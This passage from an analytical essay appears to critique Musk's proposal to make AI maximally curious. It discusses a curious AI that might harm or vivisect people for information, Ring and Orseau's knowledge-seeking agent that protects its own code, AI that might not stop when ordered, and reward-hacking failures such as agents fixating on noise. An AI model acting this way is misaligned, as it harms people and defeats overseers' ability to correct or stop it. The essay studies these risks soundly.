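The weights matter too. Suppose an AI adds up its values the way experimenters add a curiosity reward to a task reward, and harming a group of people subtracts 10 from the total. With a weight of 1 on curiosity, it would carry out a harmful experiment that had a curiosity reward of 12. Halving the weight would stop that experiment but not one with a reward of 25, and a more capable AI would presumably think of more informative experiments. A strict rule against harming people would avoid the problem if the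 AI obeyed it, but the AI would then be curious only within limits that someone else had set.

Curiosity might still be useful as a fallback. If the other values failed to take hold, a curious AI would have some reason to keep people around, while an AI whose goals had nothing to do with people would have none. This is close to what Musk means when he says that trying is better than not trying, and it holds even if an AI could find something more interesting. Alexander doubts it because he suspects that the goals closest to the good kind of curiosity are unusually bad ones, and he adds that he really doesn't want to be vivisected. An AI with no interest in people might kill them for their resources, but it wouldn't keep them alive as experimental subjects. Someone who accepts this has to weigh a better chance of survival against a chance of something worse than extinction.

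Alexander would rather train AI to follow orders. An owner could then order the AI to be curious and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. An AI that was curious from the start might not stop. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, for example, protects its own code because it can't learn without that code. Companies can also practise this training on today's models, which already do office work for people. It is unclear what a maximally curious model would do in an office.

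Step 1 of Musk's argument rules out relying on obedience, because he thinks it is foolish to expect to control something a million times more intelligent than people. If he is right, obedience will fail when it matters most, and safety will depend on the AI's values alone. Neither side has evidence about systems that intelligent. But Musk's pessimism also applies to his own proposal, because xAI would have to instil curiosity with much the same training methods that other companies use to instil obedience.

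### Whether evidence from game agents carries over

A defender of Musk's proposal can point out that, unlike an advanced AI, the agents that got stuck on televisions were small networks that had learned only in a maze or a game.

The first difference is that a capable system can recognize noise. An agent in a maze could discover that a channel was random only by failing to predict it, whereas a language model can already explain why nobody learns anything by staring at static. The second is that the character of a trained system can differ from the reward used to train it. A child whose parents praise good questions may grow up to love questions and care little about praise. Similarly, an AI that had earned a curiosity reward for good research might come to enjoy research and ignore a television, even though watching it would earn more reward.

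Recognizing noise helps only if the agent has a reason to avoid it. The perfect surprise-seeker on the alarm machine knew that the colours were random and still chose the coloured display. Changing the reward changed the outcome, but the theorem on information gain guarantees only good evidence, not the safety of people who might be harmed in collecting it.

An AI can end up wanting something other than the reward it was trained on, and this weakens both Musk's argument and the case against it. If nobody can tell what an AI will want after training on a curiosity reward, calculations about perfect maximizers may not describe it. Musk's argument may not describe it either, because step 8 also predicts an AI's behavior from its goal. A designer can't count on this mismatch to remove the AI's interest in static and keep its interest in people.

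More capable agents can also find new ways to satisfy a measure of curiosity. No game-playing agent could have used the secret-key device to earn reward, or planned to neglect a skill to be rewarded for relearning it. Some failures, such as firing a gun at the wall, should disappear as agents improve, but experiments with small agents can't reveal the failures that only more capable agents can produce.

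Some evidence comes from language models and people, which fall between the two extremes. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model, which is far larger than the networks in the mazes, a novelty bonus. Without their filter for irrelevant text, it did worse than with no bonus. In an experiment by Modirshanechi and colleagues, some people kept returning to the random region although they had nothing to gain there. Both results make it harder to believe that intelligence alone solves the problem, though neither involved anything close to a superintelligence.
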